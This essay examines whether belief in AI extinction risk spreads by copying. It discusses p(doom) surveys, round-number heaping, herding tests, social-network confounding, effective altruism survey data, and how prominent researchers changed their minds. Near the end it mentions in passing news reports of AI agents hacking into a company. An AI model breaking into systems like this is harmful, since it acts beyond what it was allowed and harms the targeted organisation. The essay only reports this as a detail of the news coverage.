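Comparing two people's wording is not enough to show whether they have the same reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) therefore compares the reasons that guests gave on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often interviews scientists and technologists. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning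 and had no reservations about 196.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired pessimistic chains with optimistic ones and looked for the premises on which they conflicted. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the basic disagreements but only 29% of the premises. Forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements and 11% of the premises. Current facts made up only 19% of the disagreements but 39% of the premises.

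The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a disaster. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences as they go. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a failure.

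If believers had all learned one script, they should give the same reason, but the pessimists on the podcast gave different ones. The study grouped the reasoning on each side by the mechanism it relied on and found more than 30 mechanisms on both sides. The main pessimistic one, a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. Across all the topics in the study, pessimistic conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47.

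This counts somewhat against the idea that these people adopted the conclusion without the reasoning. It is weak evidence about believers in general, because Fridman invites people who have something to say, and most have spent years explaining their views in public. The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely the language models divided them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and they point out that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning that led to their opinions. For example, a guest could have adopted the belief from friends and learned the arguments afterwards.

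### What a proper study of texts would need

Language models have made shared phrasing even weaker evidence of copying. If two strangers ask a chatbot to improve their essays, both essays may come back with the same expressions. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million abstracts for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure may be different for essays about AI risk, but a study of recent essays would have to allow for the effect. Chatbots can also hide copying by quickly rewording borrowed passages.

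A good study would collect dated texts by both believers and skeptics, ideally including many from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It would look for unusual mistakes and trace each to its earliest appearance. It would exclude acknowledged quotations, like the one in Stuff, and repetitions by the same author, like the plane comparison.

A study would also have to measure how often people make each mistake independently. Researchers could give several hundred people the AI Impacts page, ask them to summarise it in a sentence and count how many write "half of AI researchers". If a third of them do, finding the phrase in a second text favours copying over independent error by at most 3 to 1. If only one person in 500 attaches the 10% figure to the wrong question, that error is stronger evidence of copying and worth tracing.

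The study would then need to connect the texts to what their writers believed. It could check whether the writers had expressed fear of AI before they first repeated the mistake, and how they reacted to a correction. A writer who fixes the number but keeps the belief probably didn't base the belief on it. Writers may also keep using the wrong number because they never saw the correction. False claims have survived for decades after researchers exposed them, even in academic publishing, according to *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*.

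Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI risk. The podcast study comes closest, and researchers could use its interviews, which go back to 2018, to check whether later guests repeated the arguments of earlier ones. They would need the original transcripts, because the summaries are in the language models' words. The models also added unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions, so two guests might seem to share an assumption that neither expressed.

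## Clustered probability figures

Many people who worry about AI state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and researchers can compare these figures. If people copy them, their answers should cluster near a prominent person's figure and move when that figure moves. Suppose a famous scientist says 10% in March and 20% in October. If her admirers' answers cluster at 10% in the spring and at 20% by December, they may have copied her. But an alarming experiment published in September could also have changed her mind and theirs separately.

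Answers also cluster for other reasons. People like to give round numbers, so answers pile up on values such as 5%, 10% and 50%, a pattern called heaping. The wording of a question can push everyone towards the same figure, and people who have read the same evidence may arrive at similar estimates. People inside an AI laboratory may also give a p(doom) of 10% simply to express extreme uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

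### Why agreement on 10% says little

Suppose people only ever answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and let p₁ to p₅ be the shares who choose each answer. Two people who have never influenced each other then give the same answer with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅² = 1/5 + (p₁ − 1/5)² + … + (p₅ − 1/5)²

If two colleagues each choose independently from five equally popular answers, the chance that they match is 20%, and it is higher if some answers are more popular than others. With shares of 10%, 25%, 35%, 20% and 10%, it is 24.5%. Thirty colleagues form 435 pairs, so about 107 pairs would match on average even if none of the colleagues had ever discussed AI.

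As with misprints, a match is stronger evidence of copying when the figure is rare. If 35% of people would say 10% without copying, a match on 10% favours copying over independent judgment by at most 1 / 0.35, or about 2.9 to 1. If only one person in 200 would say 7% without copying, a match on 7% favours copying by up to 200 to 1. But two people could also both get 7% by putting the same inputs into the same published model of AI risk, without either copying the other's conclusion.

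People can also give the same figure without having the same opinion. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests describing a person's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. Someone at 0.25, 0.75 and 0 thinks nothing is left unknown, while someone at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 admits to knowing almost nothing. Both could report a p(doom) of 25%, because each puts a quarter of their certainty on catastrophe.

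### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, whose 2022 survey gave rise to the "half of AI researchers" claim, has since run two larger surveys. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

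In 2023, AI Impacts kept both versions of its extinction question from 2022, the general one about future AI advances and the narrower one about losing control of AI. It also added a third version, which covers only the next 100 years.

| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
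| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three versions combined |

The 2023 range in the last row comes from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, whose paper also counts a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Heaping can explain the difference. If few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, the median is 5% when 49% of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. A slight shift in the answers would therefore have been enough to double the median, though someone who saw only the medians might think that researchers had followed a prominent person to a higher figure.

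The individual answers are much too scattered for most researchers to have copied one person. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. In the newest survey, 49% of respondents gave less than 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

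Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got answers that look much more like copying. The median answer was 10%, the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was only 4.6 points. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models probably reproduce what people have written, including published surveys. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. The comparison with people is rough, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread somewhat. Also, if people copied several different leaders, their answers would form several clusters and might look widely scattered overall.

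Grace reports that in 2023, respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most had a median answer of 5%, the same as everyone else. If researchers had picked up the figure by spending time among people who worry about AI, those who had hardly encountered the subject should have given a different one. This is only weak evidence against copying, because respondents favor round numbers, which makes it easy for two groups to have the same median. The result also suggests that many researchers who say 5% haven't thought about the question for long.

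The median answer to the general question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although prominent people had begun to warn about AI in the meantime. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) notes that the 2023 survey took place after the release of GPT-4 and two widely publicised letters about AI safety. But heaping could have hidden a small change, and AI Impacts had expanded its pool of researchers from two venues to six.

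### How the question affects the answer

Some researchers think the survey's questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, and he argued that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because respondents were asked about extinction without being told how it would happen.

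Grace replied that it's important to know whether AI researchers see extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. In her FAQ, she adds that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Her team also asks similar questions in different ways to see whether the wording matters. The three extinction questions don't include the assumption that a superhuman machine will exist, so Dietterich's objection to that assumption applies to other parts of the survey.

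Wording affects some answers. In the newest survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. If Dietterich is right, the survey's framing is an outside cause that could make respondents' figures too high or too similar.

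An experiment reported in 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found a far larger effect. The institute asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The people who used the second format had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples.

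Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a minuscule probability. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also give answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. As far as she knows, nobody else has observed people overstating tiny probabilities by so much. She also points out that if 5% were a slip, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should give lower figures than those who haven't, but their figures are similar or somewhat higher.

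The experiment is still useful for studying copying, because a number that someone remembers should stay the same when the format changes. Someone who got 10% from a famous scientist can easily write it as "1 in 10". The size of the effect suggests that most of these respondents had no figure in mind and came up with one on the spot. Researchers could ask committed believers in AI risk for their p(doom) in both formats, a few weeks apart. Believers whose answers differed widely would probably have neither copied their figure nor worked it out, while those whose answers agreed could have done either.

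### Differences within groups and between them

If people copy their colleagues, their probability figures should vary little within groups and a lot between them. Selection would also produce this pattern, because an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe attracts people who think one is likely. Shared reasoning can produce it too, if colleagues discuss the same arguments.

An early example is Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. He surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk at several organisations, and 44 replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40% and the median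 30%. The mean was 80% among respondents who said they worked at MIRI and about 21% among those who said they worked at OpenAI.

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, but without them the overall mean would have been about 35%. A similar survey from around the same time shows how much recruitment and format can matter. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10%, even though it asked about a wider range of AI catastrophes, including deliberate misuse. Of the 43 who named their employer, only one worked at MIRI. Respondents chose from a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, and Bensinger suggested this made low answers seem more normal.

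The differences between groups are even larger outside the AI safety community. Lohn cites a median estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Lohn also cites a 250-fold gap between groups of concerned and skeptical forecasters. Opinions also vary widely within groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

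Reports from September 2026 by Axios and the Czech technology site SMARTmania show that prominent people's figures also differ. SMARTmania's article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, covers a series of interviews with current and former laboratory staff.

| Person | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
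| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |

These figures look more alike than they are. Hubinger and Nanda both give 10% as a minimum, so their best estimates could be far apart. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Amodei's, from 2025, includes outcomes that some people might survive. All five figures are also round numbers. The table can't show how widely opinions vary among laboratory staff, because it leaves out people who consider the danger negligible and the interviewers found participants through their own contacts.

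### Herding tests from polling and finance

Statisticians have ways to detect people who adjust their numbers to match everyone else's. In an election, a pollster who gets an unusual result may fear looking foolish and quietly change it or not publish it. The polls then agree more closely than random sampling allows. If a candidate has 50% support, a random poll of 1,000 voters has a standard error of

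√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. Twenty honest polls should therefore differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If it is only 0.8, herding is a reasonable suspicion, because chance would produce such close agreement less than once in 1,000 times. Even here there can be an innocent explanation, since pollsters who adjust their samples to match how people voted last time get steadier results.

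This test can't work for p(doom), because nobody knows how much honest answers should vary. People don't arrive at a p(doom) by drawing a random sample, so the figure has no standard error to compare with the actual spread. Ten friends who all say 10% might be herding, or they might have read the same book and rounded their answers.

Tests for herding among company analysts instead compare forecasts with outcomes. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 per share, but Elena privately expects $1.20. If she publishes $1.20 and her judgment is sound, actual earnings are about equally likely to be higher or lower. If she publishes $1.10 to stay near the others, earnings will exceed her forecast more than half the time. Researchers can collect hundreds of forecasts and check whether those above the consensus tend to be too low and those below it too high, which would suggest herding.

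AI extinction is a single event that hasn't happened and that nobody would survive to study, so nobody can check whether forecasters shaded their answers towards the consensus. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, makes the related argument in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Researchers could run the analysts' test on AI forecasts that do resolve, such as forecasts of when a system will pass a certain benchmark. This could show that some forecasters herd in general, but the same people might behave differently when they estimate the chance of extinction.

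### Before and after a named person's number

A more promising approach is to ask people for their p(doom), show them a named person's figure and ask again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a similar exercise at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then raised objections and questions. Audience members gave anonymous estimates before and after, assuming that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

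People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs. Newcomers would be more likely to change their estimates whether they were copying Soares, deferring to him or learning arguments the experts already knew. The result can't separate these explanations because the listeners heard his reasons and his opinion together. There was also no comparison group, and the wide answer ranges would have hidden any clustering on a particular number.

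Delphi studies also ask people to answer repeatedly, typically after showing them a summary of the group's previous answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds. In such a study, researchers could check whether each expert moved towards the group's figure between rounds. But if the experts also saw one another's comments, they might have moved because of a good argument.

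A better experiment would show different information to different people. Researchers could first ask 2,500 people for their p(doom) to the nearest percentage point, then randomly divide them into five groups of 500. The researchers would need to find an expert who actually gives a figure of 7%, and few participants should already know that figure.

| What the group sees before answering again | What movement towards 7% would suggest |
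|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary fluctuation between answers |
| The number 7, drawn in a lottery | Anchoring on any number they have just seen |
| The expert's figure and credentials | Deference, or copying a prominent person |
| A true statement that several other participants said 7% | Copying |
| The expert's argument, without the figure | Shared reasoning |

Each comparison would subtract whatever movement appeared in the first two groups. To separate deference from copying a prominent person, the researchers could also vary the credentials. People who defer should give more weight to an expert on AI than to a film star, while people who copy whoever is famous might not. Researchers could measure how far each person moves with

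w = (second answer − first answer) / (7 − first answer)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the number and 1 for someone who adopts it. A woman who first says 30% and then 25% has a w of 5 / 23, or about 0.22. The formula doesn't work for people who begin at 7%, so the analysis would have to leave them out.

Copying is much easier to detect when the copied figure is unusual. Suppose an expert says 7%, which 0.5% of people would say anyway, and 5% of those who see the expert's figure adopt it. About 27 people in a group of 500 who saw it would then say 7%, compared with two or three in a group of 500 who didn't. If the expert had said 10%, which 35% of people would say anyway, the counts would be about 191 in the group that saw the figure and 175 in the other. Two groups of 500 often differ by that much by chance.

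In September 2026, news coverage exposed a huge audience to Hubinger's estimate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger supported him and put the risk at more than 10%, and the L.A. Times used the figure in its headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Researchers who had asked people for a p(doom) in August could ask the same people again and see whether more of them now say 10%. But 10% is one of the hardest figures to test because so many people choose it anyway. The coverage also included arguments and reports of AI agents hacking into a company, so a rise in worry wouldn't show that people had copied Hubinger. A sharp rise in answers of exactly 10%, with no similar rise at 5% or 20%, would be better evidence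 of copying, although people who were already worried might have borrowed his number just to express their fear.

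## Timing: who came to believe, when, and after contact with whom

If belief in AI risk passes from person to person, people should tend to adopt it after their friends do. A researcher could check this by surveying people about when they and their friends came to believe it, and would probably find this pattern. But the same pattern would appear if people befriended others who were already likely to reach the same conclusion.

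### Friends who agree without influencing each other

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, nobody influences anybody. Two hundred of them are receptive to warnings about AI, perhaps because, like Jo, they have feared runaway technology since they were teenagers. Of these, 60% believe that AI could end humanity, compared with 5% of the other 800. Everyone has one close friend, and all the friendships are mutual. Of the receptive people, 90% have a receptive friend. The other 20 have unreceptive friends, so 20 of the 800 unreceptive people (2.5%) have a receptive friend.

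The chance that a receptive person's friend believes is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 54.5%. For an unreceptive person it is 0.025 × 0.6 + 0.975 × 0.05, or 6.4%. That gives these expected numbers:

| | Have a believing friend | Of these, believe | Have no believing friend | Of these, believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 109 | 65 (60%) | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| Not receptive | 51 | 3 (5%) | 749 | 37 (5%) |
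| Everyone | 160 | 68 (42%) | 840 | 92 (11%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that friends make no difference, but the bottom row alone would suggest that a believing friend almost quadruples a person's chance of believing.

A researcher who knew who was receptive could compare equally receptive people, and the false effect would disappear. In practice she would have to estimate receptiveness, perhaps with a questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of receptive people and 80% of unreceptive people. Among those it labels receptive, 54% of people with a believing friend believe, against 23% of those without. Most of the false effect remains even though she has controlled for receptiveness as the questionnaire measures it.

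*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proved that this problem is general. The paper begins with the question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Joey and his friend Ian both jump. If Joey's example inspired Ian, restraining Joey would have tended to keep Ian on the bridge. If they became friends because they both love thrills, restraining Joey would have made no difference to Ian. Someone who only sees them both jump cannot tell which explanation is right.

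Knowing who jumped first doesn't show whether one friend influenced the other. If Joey jumped yesterday, that suggests he likes thrills. Because friends resemble each other, it also suggests that Ian likes thrills, so Joey's jump helps predict whether Ian will jump today even if Ian ignores him. To separate influence from selection, a researcher must measure either all the shared traits that affect the behaviour or all those that affect who becomes friends, or else make strong assumptions about how the traits work.

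One proposed solution, from Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people who had a hidden trait and no influence on one another. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, people still seemed to be influenced more by the friends they named than by the people who named them. In AI risk, thousands of people follow a few famous researchers who have never heard of them. Followers who change their minds after one of these researchers does may look influenced when they aren't.

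Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people started with random opinions and copied their friends, most of whom shared a social trait with them. After a while the trait predicted people's opinions, although it had no effect on them. So if programmers fear AI more than other people do, that doesn't show that their technical knowledge led them to the belief, because they may have copied other programmers.

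Network researchers use "influence" for any effect one person has on another, including copying, deference and passing on a good argument. Proving that one person influenced another's belief would therefore not prove copying.

### How much apparent contagion disappeared

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured how much similarity between friends can be mistaken for influence. Their data covered 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger and included the day each adopter took up Yahoo Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007. Adoption looked contagious, because friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if the dates were random.

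Aral and colleagues then paired each user who had an adopting friend with a user who had none but was equally likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics, including location, type of phone and online reading. In the first comparison, users with an adopting friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. Across the study, ignoring selection exaggerated influence by 300% to 700%.

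Selection also explained much of the clustering in time. People who like new gadgets tend to have friends with the same taste, and all of them adopt early. For friends who adopted on the same day, the random comparison overestimated influence by about 200%.

Influence could account for at most 49.8% of the adoptions by people with an adopting friend. The true share may be lower, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, because friends may also share traits that Yahoo didn't record. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020) later found support for this concern in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*. They inferred people's preferences from their earlier choices, and matching on those preferences reduced the estimate of influence more than matching on observable characteristics did.

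An outside cause can be just as misleading. In the 1950s, the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel recorded when doctors in four Illinois towns began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their book *Medical Innovation* became a classic account of how a new practice spreads through a profession. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalyzed the data and included advertising, which the original study had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year.

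Van den Bulte and Lilien used four measures of each doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug. When they ignored advertising, the effect of exposure was statistically significant on all four, and the most exposed doctors had two to three times the odds of adopting the drug that doctors with no exposure had. When they included the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, the effect wasn't significant on any of the measures.

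The doctors may still have influenced one another. Lederle's advertising and the number of adopting colleagues grew together, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, and data on 121 doctors may not be enough to separate their effects. One of the four estimates remained positive, at a little under half its original size. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, found that other doctors still had an effect after controls for salespeople and other marketing, so nobody can tell in advance whether contagion will survive these checks.

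The shape of a growth curve is also poor evidence. New ideas often win followers slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that differences between people can produce this S-shaped curve, which many people take as a sign of contagion. Suppose AI improves steadily and each person, without talking to the others, starts to worry once it reaches a certain level. If the dates when people start to worry follow a bell curve with a mean of year 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the share who worry will follow an S-shaped curve, reaching 2% by year 2, 16% by year 3.5, 50% by year 5 and 98% by year 8.

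### Designs that do better

Shalizi writes in *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, notes he updated in 2025, that he is convinced social influence happens, but that most studies of it "provide us with no information whatsoever". Some study designs avoid the worst of this problem.

The best evidence would come from letting chance decide who meets whom. Economists have studied roommates at Dartmouth College because they were assigned at random. The organisers of a popular course on AI risk could use a lottery to place some applicants in a discussion group with committed believers, give others the same readings to study alone, and ask the rest to wait. If the discussion group changed more minds than the readings alone did, contact with believers would have had an effect of its own, though this might be because the believers explained the arguments better than the readings did.

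Researchers could then check whether the belief spread beyond the course by surveying one friend of each applicant. Suppose 30% of the friends of unsuccessful applicants believe in the danger, and 35% of the friends of successful ones do. The study would need about 1,400 friends in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, used random variation in the weather to study influence among about 1.1 million runners. Rain in one city keeps people there from running but has no direct effect on their friends in a dry city, so if the friends also run less, influence is the likely reason. They found that running spreads between friends. A similar test for beliefs about AI is hard to find because news about AI reaches both cities at once. A local event might work, such as a public lecture that changes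 minds in one town and gets no coverage elsewhere.

Researchers could also survey people before and after a precise date of contact, such as a new job or a move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI researchers live. Suppose 20% of a group believe in the danger in each of three surveys before they move, and 45% do three months after. The sudden jump suggests the move mattered. If the figures before the move were instead 20%, 28% and 37%, growing concern may have been the reason they moved. A single survey before the move couldn't distinguish these cases. Even a sudden jump might have another cause, since a new job also brings new information and new incentives.

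When none of this is possible, researchers can calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a trait makes people a times as likely to believe and is b times as common among people with a believing friend as among people without one. On its own, it can make a believing friend appear to multiply the chance of belief by at most

ab / (a + b − 1)

In the invented town, receptive people are 12 times as likely to believe as other people, so a is 12. They make up 68% of the people with a believing friend and 11% of the people without one, so b is about 6.3. The formula gives a maximum ratio of 4.4, above the observed 3.9, so selection could explain the whole observed ratio. If the researcher had good reason to think a and b were at most 3, selection could produce a ratio of only 1.8, and something else would have to explain the rest. In his notes, Shalizi recommends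 more elaborate methods of this kind by Tyler VanderWeele, and by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan.

### What happens to effective altruists after they join

The best data on changing views about AI comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many first join because they care about global poverty and later decide that AI is more important. A skeptic might say they absorb the belief from the people around them.

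Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who had answered the effective altruism movement's survey in both 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, 36 of them (19.6%) raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and 7 (3.8%) lowered it from that level. More people lowered poverty (17) than raised it (9).

The same people answered both surveys, so newcomers who already cared about AI can't explain these changes. Dropout could explain some of the difference, because people who had lost interest in AI may not have answered the second survey. But if equal numbers had moved in each direction, people who moved towards AI would have had to answer at about five times the rate of those who moved away, which seems too large a gap for dropout alone to explain.

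It is harder to say what changed their minds. In March 2016, between the two surveys, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before many experts had expected a machine to do it. Members also spent those two years reading arguments about AI and talking to people who had accepted them. Hurford and Barnett had no comparison group of similar people outside the movement, so their data can't show how much each of these contributed. The survey also asked about priorities, and someone can give AI a high priority without thinking catastrophe likely if she thinks the problem is neglected.

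Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* was larger but relied on members' memories. Of 1,944 respondents, 42% said they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Of those who had switched, 57% had left global poverty, and a little over half now favoured the long-term future, a category that includes AI. Members of LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, had 2.5 times the odds of making AI a top priority, after controls for other differences. But anyone can join LessWrong, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to join.

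People who switched causes had been members for an average of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 years for those who didn't. If contact gradually converted people, the gap should be much larger. This is slight evidence against slow conversion, but the figures cover switches to any cause, not just AI risk, and people may change their minds soon after they join.

Dropout is a bigger problem when researchers compare long-standing members with new ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members favour AI, and nobody changes their mind. If 10% of those 300 leave, along with 40% of the other 700, then 270 of the remaining 690 will favour AI, and the share will have risen from 30% to 39%.

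Nobody knows how close this is to the truth. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* estimated dropout by checking how many people who had joined by a certain year still appeared in later surveys. That method misses some departures, because people who joined early but skipped the first surveys can replace those who left in the count. In *Retention in EA*, a staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked people who knew about the subject why members leave. Nine gave reasons in a category that combined disagreement about causes, poor cultural fit and personal conflicts. Disagreement seems to drive some people away, but the answers don't show whether skeptics of AI risk leave more often than believers.

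In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, AI tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, and about 70% of respondents called it a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged members rated it higher than others did. Only AI and animal welfare have risen in the ratings since 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. New AI systems are an obvious explanation for the rise in AI's rating but don't explain the rise for animal welfare, so something within the movement may also have changed.

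### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Two of the most famous people to become worried about AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work that underlies modern AI. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) recounts that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier. Hinton told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away and was now lowering his estimate. Bengio had signed an open letter that March, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months.

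The dates fit the idea that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of new models. Other researchers had been warning about AI for years, so if hearing from believers had been enough, both could have changed their minds much earlier. If contact alone was equally likely to convert someone in any half-year over a decade, there would be a 5% chance of it happening in the half-year after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT caused the change, the chance might be 60%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of that explanation.

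But people also talked about AI risk much more after ChatGPT was released. If half of the decade's persuasive conversations took place in those six months, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2. To improve on these invented figures, a historian would need to know whom each man talked to about the danger, and when, before and after the release.

The order in which Hinton and Bengio spoke out is weak evidence of whether one followed the other. Hinton resigned in order to speak, so he must have become worried before he resigned. Bengio's signature came before Hinton's resignation, but that doesn't show that Bengio became worried first. They had also known each other for decades and had seen the same new models.

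LeCun also saw those models and had known both men for just as long, but his p(doom) stayed below 1%. Seeing the models and having worried colleagues was therefore not enough to convince everyone in the same position. But LeCun worked for Meta, which was building its own AI systems, so he may have had different incentives.

### One post with 100 million views

Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 reached far more people than earlier ones that gave much the same warning. Lichtenberg compares it with two others:

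| Author | Company they left | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post may have started a cascade. A post can pass some threshold of visibility for a trivial reason, such as an algorithm's timing or who shares it first, and then attract more attention because it already has so much. He refers in particular to the availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible, and adds that it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

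His other explanation is that the public had turned against the AI industry because of data centres. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton resigned. Polls first found majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Coxon's accusation against AI companies therefore reached an audience that already disliked those companies. Lichtenberg thinks both explanations may be right, since a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start.

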